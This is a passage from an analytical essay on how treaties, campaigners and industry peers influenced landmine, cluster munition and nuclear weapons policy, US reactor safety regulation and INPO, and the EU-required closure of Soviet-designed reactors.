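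Gleditsch and colleagues found that the treaty had no statistically significant effect on governments' use of mines once their model accounted for the fact that governments that had used mines before were much less likely to sign. In a simple comparison, governments that had signed were significantly less likely to use mines, but a government may have unrecorded reasons both to sign and to avoid mines. To allow for these, they jointly estimated whether the government signed, whether the armed group signed, and whether the government used mines.

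That finding is a little weaker than it sounds. On the model's scale, signing lowered mine use by 0.65 in the simple comparison and by 0.55 in the fuller one. The estimate hardly shrank, but its uncertainty nearly doubled, so it went from almost three standard errors from zero to just over one. The data are compatible with a treaty that did nothing and with one that worked about as well as the simple comparison suggested. The measure of mine use is also rough, because it includes improvised bombs and devices that a soldier sets off by remote control, which the treaty does not ban.

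For armed groups, the same adjustment had the opposite effect. Groups that signed Geneva Call's pledge at first appeared to use mines as much as other groups did, but in the adjusted results the pledge significantly reduced their use. Gleditsch and colleagues suggest that such groups seldom get formal recognition and may be unusually vulnerable to monitoring. If so, Geneva Call had something they wanted, even though it had no power over them. Fifty groups in ten countries had signed by the end of 2014.

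Sceptics such as the political scientist Daniel Drezner have also argued that most signatories had no mines in stock when they ratified the treaty. But 94 members have now finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch. Some of those mines were old, and some governments destroyed theirs before joining, but these members still did more than sign the treaty.

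Finland is perhaps the best evidence that the treaty changed a country's policy. It stayed out in 1997 because it has a long border with Russia and its army valued mines. It joined in 2012, after years as an exception within the European Union, and then destroyed about a million mines. Poland, which had signed in 1997 but waited until 2012 to ratify, destroyed a similar number. Both countries gave up large stockpiles, but at a time when neither expected a war.

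### Cluster munitions and the decision of one manufacturer

Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, many of which fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. When talks under the 1980 convention stalled again in 2006, Norway started separate negotiations, as Canada had done for landmines. A conference in Dublin adopted a ban in May 2008, again without the United States, Russia or China. Allies of the United States secured an article that lets members take part in military operations with countries that still use the weapon.

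Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, is one of the few cases that show how such a ban affects a firm in a country that never accepted it. Norway's government pension fund sold its Textron shares after the treaty, and other investors also excluded producers of the weapon. Saudi Arabia then used Textron's bombs in Yemen, and campaigners publicised the remains. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended further deliveries to the Saudis, and that August Textron announced that it would stop production. It told investors that orders had fallen and that it depended on foreign sales, which the political climate had made it hard to get government approval for.

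Textron's explanation suggests that it stopped because of pressure, mainly through its own government. The company did not claim that anyone had changed its mind about the weapon. Losing export licences probably mattered more than losing shareholders, because a company can usually find other investors but cannot sell a bomb abroad without permission. Still, the stigma helps explain why export licences for cluster bombs were so much harder to defend than licences for ordinary bombs. Production ended, but the United States kept its stockpile and began sending cluster shells from it to Ukraine in July 2023. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty.

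### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No government had left the Mine Ban Treaty when Gleditsch and colleagues were working on their data. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left in 2025 and 2026. Membership fell only from 164 to 162, because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in the same period, but some of the states that left once had large stocks and now want to rebuild them. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, as The National reports from *Landmine Monitor 2026*. That is roughly fourteen times as many as it destroyed. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies, which would begin to revive a trade that had almost ended. Finland plans to start making a million mines in 2028, about the number it got rid of.

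Ukraine took a different and legally worse course, announcing in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty while it fought Russia, which has used mines on a huge scale. The treaty contains no right to suspend it, and its clause on wartime withdrawal would have kept Ukraine bound if it had tried to leave. Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed ones and types that drones can drop. Because Ukraine was still a member, the treaty's strict exit rule, which the United States had tried to soften in Oslo, led to a violation instead of a withdrawal.

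The same report counts 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other unexploded weapons in 2025, the most since 2020 and nearly twice the 3,678 reported for 2014 in the 2015 edition. Civilians made up 84 per cent. But the total is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members. The number in Syria rose by more than half, mainly because refugees were returning to land that already had mines and shells in it. The count also includes casualties from shells and bombs the treaty does not cover, and from bombs made by armed groups.

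The withdrawals are more damaging evidence because they fit a simple explanation of the whole record. In the model that Gleditsch and colleagues use, a government weighs the reputation it gains by signing against the military disadvantage of giving up mines. Suppose Finland values the reputation at 10 and the disadvantage is 6 in 2012, so it joins. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine the disadvantage rises to 20, and Finland leaves even if it still values the reputation at 10. On this view, the campaign persuaded governments to value a clean record, but never more than their defence. The withdrawing states gave a similar reason, citing the "security situation in our region".

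The withdrawals raise the question of whether an outsiders' norm holds only while the weapon seems unnecessary. The campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, says that the withdrawals and the new production are dangerous but "do not define the treaty", and she points to Lebanon, which joined in the middle of a conflict. Lebanon is a fair counterexample, although its main experience of mines is of clearing them, and minefields would do little to stop the threats it faces. Member governments such as Colombia and the Philippines provide better support, because they fought insurgencies for years without returning to mines, even when their opponents used them. Before Ukraine, the only confirmed new use by a member's forces was in Yemen, in 2011. Norway has stayed in the treaty although it, too, borders Russia.

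So the norm held in some wars and under some threats, but governments abandoned it when they feared invasion by a much larger army. That is the situation in which minefields are most useful, and the United States had always cited it to justify its minefields in Korea. Some of what the norm achieved will last despite the withdrawals. Thirty-two members have cleared all the mines they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

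### A ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which began in 2007, deliberately copied the landmine campaign and even modeled its name on it. Its members were tired of waiting for the nuclear powers to act on the disarmament promise of 1968. Like the opponents of mines, they tried to shift the discussion from strategy to what the weapons do to people.

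Norway held a conference on that subject in March 2013, followed by Mexico in February 2014 and Austria in December 2014. Doctors, relief agencies and survivors described the effects of a nuclear explosion, and the Red Cross explained that nobody could provide adequate help after one. The number of governments attending rose from 127 to 158. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT stayed away from the first two meetings, but the United States and Britain came to the third. Austria ended it by pledging to work for a legal ban, and more than 120 states eventually supported that pledge.

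The next step was a vote in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2016, 123 states voted in committee to start negotiations, 38 voted against and 16 abstained. Ten days earlier, the United States had sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote no rather than abstain, and to stay away from any talks that followed. The paper warned that a ban could make it harder for allies to join in nuclear planning or host American forces, even if the nuclear powers never signed. Every NATO member except the Netherlands stayed away. The Dutch parliament had insisted that the government attend, partly because of a citizens' petition. When the talks opened in March 2017, the American ambassador stood outside the hall with British and French colleagues to explain why they would not take part.

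On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans making, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, and it obliges members to help victims and clean up contaminated land. It came into force in January 2021. American officials kept discouraging support for the treaty after the vote. Swedish newspapers reported in 2017 that the American defence secretary had warned Sweden that signing would damage military cooperation. Sweden had voted for the text, but it decided in 2019 not to sign, and it later joined NATO. In 2020 the United States wrote to governments that had ratified the treaty and told them they had made a strategic error. American officials probably would not have done this if they thought the treaty had no effect. Judging by the 2016 paper, they were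 worried about allies.

Outsiders could also put financial pressure on producers, as they had with Textron. The Dutch civil servants' pension fund, ABP, decided in January 2018 to sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, and cited the new treaty among its reasons. Other banks and funds have similar policies, but some are much older than the treaty. Norway's government fund excluded Northrop Grumman, Boeing and several other companies over nuclear weapons in 2006, eleven years before the treaty vote. In September 2020 Northrop Grumman won a contract worth more than $13 billion to develop the next American land-based missile. With the American government as a customer, it did not need Norway's investment. Textron had depended on sales abroad, where outsiders could make approval harder, but the makers of American nuclear missiles sell them to a single willing buyer, the American government.

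The treaty had 75 members and a further 26 signatories when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 (allAfrica, 2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks*, 2026). The members planned to use the conference, which ended on 4 December, to agree on a programme for the next five years. In a preview, *The First Review Conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Will Be Held*, the Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026) expected them to start from fifty actions they had adopted in Vienna in 2022. The open questions included an international fund for victims and how inspectors would verify the destruction of warheads if a nuclear power ever joined.

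South Africa presided over the conference, and its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, rejected rising tension as a reason to delay disarmament, according to Africanews. South Africa's own disarmament came more than twenty-five years before the treaty, so the treaty did not cause it. Do Hung Viet, who had presided over the failed NPT conference in May, spoke for Vietnam. VietnamPlus reports that he called for more members, more attention to survivors and closer work with civil society, which the members can pursue among themselves. The world still has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the General Assembly's president told the conference that he expected the number to grow.

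### Why the method did less for nuclear weapons

The campaign against mines could persuade officers that they would lose little by giving them up. Retired generals said so in public, and armies could replace a minefield with sensors, artillery or more troops. Few serving leaders of nuclear-armed states think they could replace their nuclear weapons, which they credit with preventing invasion. Once Finland's government felt threatened, it decided that mines were worth more than its reputation. A nuclear-armed government was always likely to reach the same conclusion about its arsenal sooner, because it regards those weapons as its final protection against such a threat. Campaigners reject this view of nuclear weapons. Xolisa Mabhongo, the review conference's president, said it "defies credibility" that states could keep the weapons forever and never use them, even by accident. He may be right,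 but his argument concerns risk over many decades, and a government under threat this year will give more weight to the present danger.

Alliances with the United States also helped the landmine ban but hindered the nuclear ban. By 2012 every NATO member except the United States had joined the Mine Ban Treaty. American troops in a coalition had to work with partners who could not lay mines or help to lay them, which gave Washington a practical reason for restraint. About thirty countries rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence, and some keep American bombs on their soil. The nuclear ban forbids members to host such weapons or encourage anyone to use them, so an ally that joined would have to leave part of the alliance's defence plan, and none has joined. Germany and Norway went as far as observing the members' meetings in 2022 and 2023, which the campaign treated as progress, but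 both stayed away in 2025.

The least obvious difference is how much a state can do without joining. The United States could stop exporting mines, stop making them, confine them to Korea and pay for clearing other people's, all without signing the treaty. Each step was easy enough for a government that wanted some credit, and each was visible, which gave Bower something to measure. The nuclear treaty left far fewer such steps to take. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, the NPT already forbade the recognised nuclear powers to hand them to others, and all but one of the nine nuclear-armed states had stopped testing before 2017. The new treaty mainly added a ban on possessing the weapons and on threatening to use them. A nuclear power cannot comply with either ban and keep its deterrent, because deterrence requires both having the weapon and being willing to threaten its use.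 A nuclear power that joins must take its weapons out of service at once and destroy them by a deadline, which the members have set at ten years.

The treaty may still have had partial effects on what governments say about nuclear threats and on support for victims of nuclear tests. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats five months earlier, and campaigners linked the two. But Russia's threats over Ukraine are enough to explain the declaration, and China and India had their own reasons to object to those threats. ICAN reported during the review conference that the French National Assembly had voted to expand support for people affected by French tests in Algeria and French Polynesia. France has had a compensation law since 2010,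 so the treaty did not start this, but it may have given survivors a larger audience.

Nearly all members of the nuclear ban had already renounced nuclear weapons by joining the NPT. In the terms of Downs et al., the ban is shallow for the states that signed it and extremely deep for those that did not. The Mine Ban Treaty's members ranged from countries with no mines to Finland, which had a million, and most of the treaty's measurable effect on members came from states like Finland. The nuclear ban has no comparable member yet. The most likely candidate would be an American ally that hosts no nuclear bombs and has a strong domestic movement for the ban. But since Russia invaded Ukraine, the governments that best fit that description have been asking for more nuclear protection.

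## Reactor safety in the United States: critics, the regulator and the industry's own inspectors

No court will make a nuclear-armed government join a treaty, but American electricity companies needed a federal licence for every reactor, and people who objected could ask for a hearing or sue. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also had the job of promoting nuclear power, issued these licences. Critics of a reactor were therefore usually arguing with the agency that would judge their complaint.

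They still had some success. The warm water that nuclear plants discharge can harm fish, and utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers or ponds. By 1971 most of the nuclear plants planned for inland waterways had them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, concludes in its official history that the utilities found lawsuits, delays and public hostility harder to bear than the cost of the towers.

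The AEC also gave way on radiation. In 1969 two scientists at a laboratory it funded, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, calculated that the permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it. The AEC rejected the calculation, but in June 1971 it proposed cutting permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to weaken its critics' appeal. Like Dulles in 1958, it made a concession without accepting the argument for it. The proposal also required fairly little change, because most plants in 1968 had released less than 1 per cent of the radioactive gas they were allowed and less than 3 per cent of the liquid.

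### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

At the start of 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act began requiring federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC read it narrowly, planning to rely on other agencies' assessments and to have its licensing boards look at environmental questions only if somebody raised them at a hearing. Environmentalists sued over a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay.

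The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them in July 1971. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971), the judges wrote that the AEC had to weigh environmental costs itself at every stage and could not sit back "like an umpire" and wait for others to bring it disputes. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) noted that the ruling implicitly put all other federal agencies on notice.

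The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal, although utilities with plants almost ready to open protested that they faced long delays. In October he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's political and commercial battles. The outsiders' influence is unusually easy to establish here, because the AEC had already published its rules when a court made it act differently. But the court had only told the agency what to consider, and the agency could still license a reactor after considering it.

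### Whether the water would reach the core

In a typical reactor of the period, water flowed at high pressure between tens of thousands of thin metal tubes filled with uranium pellets. The water carried away the heat and kept the tubes, known as cladding, at about 600°F. If a large pipe broke, the water would escape and the chain reaction would stop, but radioactive material in the fuel would still produce enough heat to melt the fuel. An emergency system therefore had to refill the core within about a minute.

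In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tried this on a model with a core nine inches long, against twelve feet in a real reactor. They heated the core electrically, let the water escape and injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure held the new water back, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the original break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in too many ways to show that real systems would fail. But the engineers' computer programs had not predicted the result, and the AEC was using similar programs to decide whether real systems would work.

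The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even withholding information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim standards for emergency cooling, which it hoped would settle the matter without slowing licensing.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, published a report on the failed tests that July, and two national television networks covered it the same evening. UCS's main representatives were Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, and Henry Kendall, a physicist who had advised the Pentagon. Neither was a reactor engineer. Kendall later admitted that when the report came out he had been unsure how the two main types of American reactor differed.

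The critics' best evidence came from government laboratories. Researchers at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, had found that fuel rods swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below those the interim standards allowed. Swollen rods could block the channels that cooling water flowed through. The AEC stopped paying for the experiments in June 1971. By the time the UCS group visited that November, Kendall had calculated from Oak Ridge's data that about 85 per cent of the rods might swell enough to block most or all of a channel. An Oak Ridge manager told AEC headquarters that Kendall was using the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy.

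The AEC opened a national hearing in January 1972 to avoid having the same argument over every reactor. UCS provided the technical case for sixty citizens' groups. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the other participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and a consortium of eighteen utilities. The hearing board's members were AEC employees, and the critics could not subpoena anyone. But after they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the AEC released many of its internal memoranda.

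The memoranda and the cross-examination showed how divided the AEC's experts were. Weeks before the interim standards came out, Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that assessed these systems, had warned that the calculations were too uncertain to be a clear basis for licensing. The critics' lawyer asked whether any member of the task force behind the standards could not support the official testimony, and one reluctantly raised his hand. The chairman conceded that this member understood the disputed point better than he did. P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, named 28 colleagues in the laboratories and at headquarters who he said shared his concerns.

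*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a 1970s account since put online, describes these scenes with open sympathy for the critics. Kendall himself, however, testified that the Oak Ridge people knew more than he did and that their difficulty was "that they are not heard". He and Ford could say things that an employee would lose his job for saying. Rosen had been moved to an advisory post as the hearing began. An Idaho manager who testified that headquarters was inhibiting open discussion of safety later lost his position too, though officials denied that this was a reprisal.

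### What the new rule changed

The commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued their final rule on 28 December 1973. It closely followed the staff's proposals in *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), which lowered the maximum cladding temperature in a calculated accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and limited how much of the cladding could react with steam. Companies also had to include the swelling and bursting of fuel rods in their calculations, and to redo those calculations within months.

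The two limits were meant to keep the cladding from shattering. Very hot cladding takes up oxygen from steam and turns brittle, so the emergency water might crack it, and the fragments could then obstruct the flow. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) uses the hearing records to trace both limits mainly to tests by a researcher named Hobson, who heated tubes in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into rings and crushed the rings to see whether they would bend or break. Oak Ridge scientists had argued that the metal should still have some give at around 135°C, the temperature during refilling. The staff turned this into a maximum of 17 per cent oxidation.

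Other tests, which simply cooled hot tubes suddenly, suggested that cladding could withstand more. The commissioners found the results reassuring but would not rely on them, because nobody knew all the forces that would act on a rod in a real accident. Later experiments on rods held firmly in place supported that caution.

Kendall called the changes largely cosmetic, and the NRC's history calls them small but important. In the terms used for treaties, the rule was not very deep. The staff thought some reactors might have to cut their power by up to 20 per cent until their owners improved the cooling systems, but others doubted that any would. The interim standards had also mentioned a possible oxidation limit, so the AEC might eventually have added one without the critics. It seems less likely that the AEC would have listened as closely to Oak Ridge without them, since it had just cancelled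 one of the laboratory's experiments. The limits have lasted. Engineers still treated them as the current standard in 2001, and a later Idaho National Laboratory study, *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis*, finds that their original purpose, keeping the core in a shape that water can cool, remains relevant to newer fuel.

The hearing took 135 days spread over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Each month's delay in opening a reactor could cost a utility millions of dollars, but the long hearing hurt the critics too. In autumn 1972, with the hearing unfinished, the AEC told its local boards to ignore the emergency-cooling question and go ahead with licensing seventeen plants. Kendall concluded that the main purpose of the national hearing had been to get the subject out of the local ones. The D.C. Circuit had ruled against the AEC on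 procedure over Calvert Cliffs, but it would not overrule the agency's engineering judgment. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), it upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power.

The critics had more effect on the agency itself. In 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on ordinary reactors away from the division that had neglected it, and soon demanded that the division's head, Milton Shaw, resign. The next year Congress split the AEC and gave regulation to the NRC, which had no duty to promote nuclear power. Critics had long demanded this separation, but President Nixon asked for a new agency mainly because he wanted faster licensing after the Arab oil embargo.

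### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system came on as designed. But the control panel did not show clearly what was happening, and the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water, so they reduced the emergency flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted, although very little dangerous radioactivity escaped. The hearing of 1972 and 1973 had been about whether emergency cooling equipment would work, and the AEC had expressly excluded the question of what might cause a loss of coolant.

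Before the end of the year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), based in Atlanta, to inspect how they ran their plants. Every company with a commercial power reactor in the United States belongs to it. An INPO team, which includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies, spends about two weeks at a plant. Its members watch people work, write field notes, and compare what they see with INPO's objectives for a well-run plant. They then present their findings and recommendations to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting.

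INPO also gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but its president reads them out to the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, so each learns how the others' plants are doing. A plant with a poor grade can expect another evaluation sooner than usual, with a smaller team visiting in between to check progress.

INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. It puts pressure on companies partly through embarrassment and partly through the industry's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. By 1984 the insurer would cover one utility, Philadelphia Electric, only if INPO sent the insurer every evaluation of the company's reactors. The insurer later also gave discounts for good INPO grades.

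### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, in southern Pennsylvania, shows what happened when a company did not respond to this treatment. The best record of the case is a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. The utility's president passed it on to the NRC (Austin, 1988). *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the activist group Three Mile Island Alert, covers the regulator's early involvement, including the time in 1985 when an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls.

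| | The NRC | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1985 | Cited procedural violations; saw an operator dozing | Found declining performance, then gave the plant a 5 |
| 1986 | Criticised management in a formal review; its chairman met the chief executive privately | Met the executives privately, checked progress, and raised the grade to 4 |
| 1987 | Ordered the plant shut on 31 March; in September rejected the company's account of the causes | Set up an industry panel to advise on recovery; lowered the grade to 5 again |
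| 1988 | Fined the company $1.25 million | Told the board that top management was responsible |

INPO had therefore been warning the company for more than two years before the shutdown, and had correctly identified lax supervision as a problem. But it also raised the grade in late 1986, and neither its evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors uncovered the worst behaviour. Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make its control-room staff more professional, reported it to the company's managers without result and then went to the NRC. As in the core-cooling dispute, insiders knew most about the problem but needed somebody else to act on it.

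The company's internal interviews contained allegations that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights, and that only one person had once been in the room while the reactors were running. The company at first refused to let INPO see the interviews. Pate told the chief operating officer that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts, and the officer gave in after a long conversation.

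INPO and the company then disagreed about who was to blame. The company had removed shift supervisors, operators and the plant manager, and maintained that the trouble was confined to Peach Bottom, since its other nuclear plant was doing well. Pate thought the good plant was the exception. He told the board's committee in August 1987 that the recovery plan might well be enough for the NRC to allow a restart, but that any improvement was unlikely to last without changes at the top. In January he wrote that operators throughout the country would conclude that the company had made scapegoats of its staff. INPO had warned the executives privately for three years, but Pate now asked the company to give his letter to others who could act against them: its insurer, the plant's co-owners, every director and the heads of the NRC.

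When Austin forwarded the letter, he said that it raised no new substantive issues and that senior management accepted full responsibility. Within months he and the chief executive had left. The NRC allowed the first reactor to restart in 1989. In a later statement of principles, Philadelphia Electric Company promised to communicate openly with the NRC and INPO and to provide training that met INPO's standards.

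INPO probably deserves credit for the clearest diagnosis and for pressing it as far as the company's board. But Pate's earlier letters had contained much of the same diagnosis, and they had not been enough. By 1988 two reactors had been idle for months, and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. The NRC had also independently reached a similar view of the company. At a public meeting in September 1987 it refused to accept that the problems were mainly at the plant. The chief operating officer afterwards described this as just one of the necessary hurdles.

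### Why American reactors ran better

A common measure of how well a reactor is run is how often its protection system shuts it down unexpectedly. By the industry's usual figures, this happened at the average American reactor about seven times per 7,000 hours of operation in 1980, and less than once by the late 1990s. The average radiation dose to a plant's workforce fell by more than three-quarters over the same two decades. Reactors' output rose from about 56 per cent of the maximum possible in 1980 to 88 per cent in 2000.

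At least three other causes besides INPO contributed to the improvement. After Three Mile Island, the NRC introduced new requirements for training, equipment and control rooms, and its own inspectors worked permanently at the plants. Operators were gaining experience, and many reactors were getting past the faults of their first years. Operators also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stops for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours, worth $720,000 at an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour. Some people also credit competition between power companies, but it mostly came too late to explain the improvement, because unexpected shutdowns had already fallen a long way by 1990. Every utility joined INPO at about the same time, so there are no American non-members to compare them with. This avoids the selection problem found in studies of treaties, but it also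 makes INPO's share of the improvement impossible to measure.

The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), relied instead on more than a hundred interviews. He concluded that peer pressure worked because an accident at any plant would hurt every company, and because the NRC could punish companies that ignored INPO. His interviews are better evidence of how executives felt about INPO than of how many accidents it prevented, but the Peach Bottom case fits both of his reasons.

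Suppose a reactor accident would cost its owner $1 billion and the other utilities $4 billion in lost business and new regulation, and a $20 million precaution would make it one percentage point less likely. The precaution saves the owner an expected $10 million, so the owner won't pay for it. But it saves the other utilities an expected $40 million, so they have good reason to insist on it. They had learned from Three Mile Island that one company's accident could hurt them all, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 suggested that a foreign accident could too.

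The same sum does not include the people who live near the plant, so peer pressure will leave them out too. Utilities also have little reason to press one another for a rule that would cost them all money. At the core-cooling hearing, General Electric was willing to accept the interim standards but wanted nothing stricter, and the other three manufacturers wanted them weakened. Peers are good at bringing a bad plant up to a standard that most plants already meet. The demand for a higher standard came from outsiders and government scientists, and the companies probably would not have made it themselves.

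INPO's secrecy probably makes managers more candid, but it makes leniency hard to detect. In 1992 the appeals court in Washington let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a group founded by Ralph Nader, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them. Peach Bottom's neighbours had no right to see the inspectors' report when the plant received its first 5, after the evaluation of December 1985, although the company's insurer did. A regulator may also be tempted to leave too much to the industry. The watchdog group POGO took the title of its 1999 report, *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

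## Soviet-designed reactors and the price of joining the European Union

People who lived near Peach Bottom could complain to a regulator with the power to shut the plant down. The countries downwind of Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had no such regulator when a reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The accident gave Western governments a strong reason to care about other states' reactors, but little influence over them. Van Oudenaren (2001), in *The Limits of Conditionality*, finds that they gained an important direct role only after communism collapsed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and elsewhere could then visit the plants and learn details that the Soviet bloc had kept secret.

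Western governments first tried advice and grants, then a treaty. Several of the reactors they most wanted to close kept running until the European Union (EU) made closure a condition of membership.

### The two designs that worried Western experts

One was the RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl. A reactor needs something to slow its neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. In most Western reactors the cooling water does this, so the chain reaction dies down if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and the water mainly absorbs some of them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, but the graphite still slows them. The reaction can then speed up and boil more water. Engineers reduced this effect after 1986, but Western experts thought the flaw could never be fully removed.

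The other was the VVER-440/230, the oldest Soviet pressurised water reactor still in wide use. It slows its neutrons with water, as Western reactors do, but it lacks a full containment, the steel and concrete structure meant to hold in radioactive material if a large pipe breaks. The RBMKs at Ignalina, in Lithuania, lacked one too. Experts also feared that the steel vessels around the older VVER cores were turning brittle with age.

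When the Soviet Union broke up, 26 reactors of these two designs were running: fifteen in Russia, three in Ukraine, two at Ignalina, four at Kozloduy in Bulgaria and two at Bohunice in what is now Slovakia. In 1992 the G7 group of large industrial democracies adopted a plan under which Western governments would pay for quick, fairly cheap repairs to the worst reactors, press for their closure as soon as practical, and offer more substantial help with newer designs. Officials called the two older designs "non-upgradable", but the EU's auditors later called an upgrade to Western standards "uneconomical". That is a judgment about cost rather than physical possibility, and how much to spend on safety is partly a political choice.

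### Grants, and promises that slipped

In 1991, IAEA inspectors at Kozloduy found poor work practices, little structured training and incomplete operating procedures. They told the Bulgarian government that it was imprudent to keep running the reactors in that condition. Bulgaria shut the two oldest for repairs and restarted them in late 1992.

In June 1993 Bulgaria made a firmer promise, agreeing to close units 1 and 2 by the end of 1997 and units 3 and 4 by the end of 1998. In return, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) gave it 24 million ECU, which the euro later replaced one for one, for fire protection, control-room equipment and other improvements.

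The repairs made the reactors safer, but they also gave the owner a reason to keep them running. The programme cost 125 million ECU, of which the state company that ran Kozloduy paid 58 million. According to Van Oudenaren, the company became increasingly reluctant to write off that investment after four years. A new government took office after elections in December 1994, and by mid-1995 officials claimed that units 3 and 4 could run until 2010 or later. That October the G7's ambassadors asked Bulgaria not to restart unit 1 without more tests on its vessel. Officials replied that Bulgarian institutes and the Russian designers had already tested it thoroughly. One commentator called the signing of the 1993 agreement "an act of national nihilism". All four reactors were still running when the deadlines passed.

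Russia accepted conditions on EBRD money in the same year and soon broke them. Lithuania and Slovakia also evaded or violated early commitments. Ukraine, which hoped to join the EU one day but was not a candidate, shut the last reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000. By then the EBRD's grants for the closure exceeded a billion euros, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Even so, Van Oudenaren thinks Western-backed repairs may be one reason there has been no second Chernobyl, though he accepts that nobody can prove it.

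### A treaty without penalties

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, concluded in June 1994, relies on peer review. Each member reports on the safety of its own plants, and the others read the report and question it at regular meetings. This resembles INPO's peer inspections, but no insurer raises a country's premiums after a bad review and no regulator can close its plants. Under the convention, a state should shut a reactor it cannot upgrade, but the timing may depend on energy supplies and on social and economic effects, all of which Bulgaria could cite.

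Every country with Soviet-built reactors eventually joined. Refusing would have looked bad, and joining did not oblige any country to close a particular plant by a set date.

### Closure dates as a condition of membership

In December 1998 EU leaders agreed to use the accession process "as a lever" for nuclear safety and early reactor closures, according to a British government answer in Hansard (1999). By the time the government gave that answer a year later, Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had all announced closure timetables.

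The planned lifetimes and closures in this table come from the European Court of Auditors' *EU Financial Assistance for the Decommissioning of Nuclear Plants in Bulgaria, Lithuania* (2011). The sums come from the Court's follow-up, *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016), and include money then planned up to 2020.

| Reactors | End of design life | Agreed closure | Actual closure | EU support, 1999–2020 |
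|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina 1 and 2 | 2013 and 2017 | Before 2005; by end of 2009 | 2004 and 2009 | €1,818 million |
| Bohunice V1, units 1 and 2 | 2008 and 2010 | 2006 and 2008 | 2006 and 2008 | €849 million |
| Kozloduy 1 and 2 | 2004 and 2005 | Before 2003 | 2002 | €1,143 million for all four units |
| Kozloduy 3 and 4 | 2011 | 2006 | 2006 | (included above) |

All eight reactors closed on time. Together they lost 36 years of operation relative to their design lives, including 17 at Ignalina and only four at Bohunice. The loss was probably larger, because owners often extend a reactor's life. Russia still runs two reactors of the older pressurised type at Kola and has extended their planned lives to 60 years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Armenia*.

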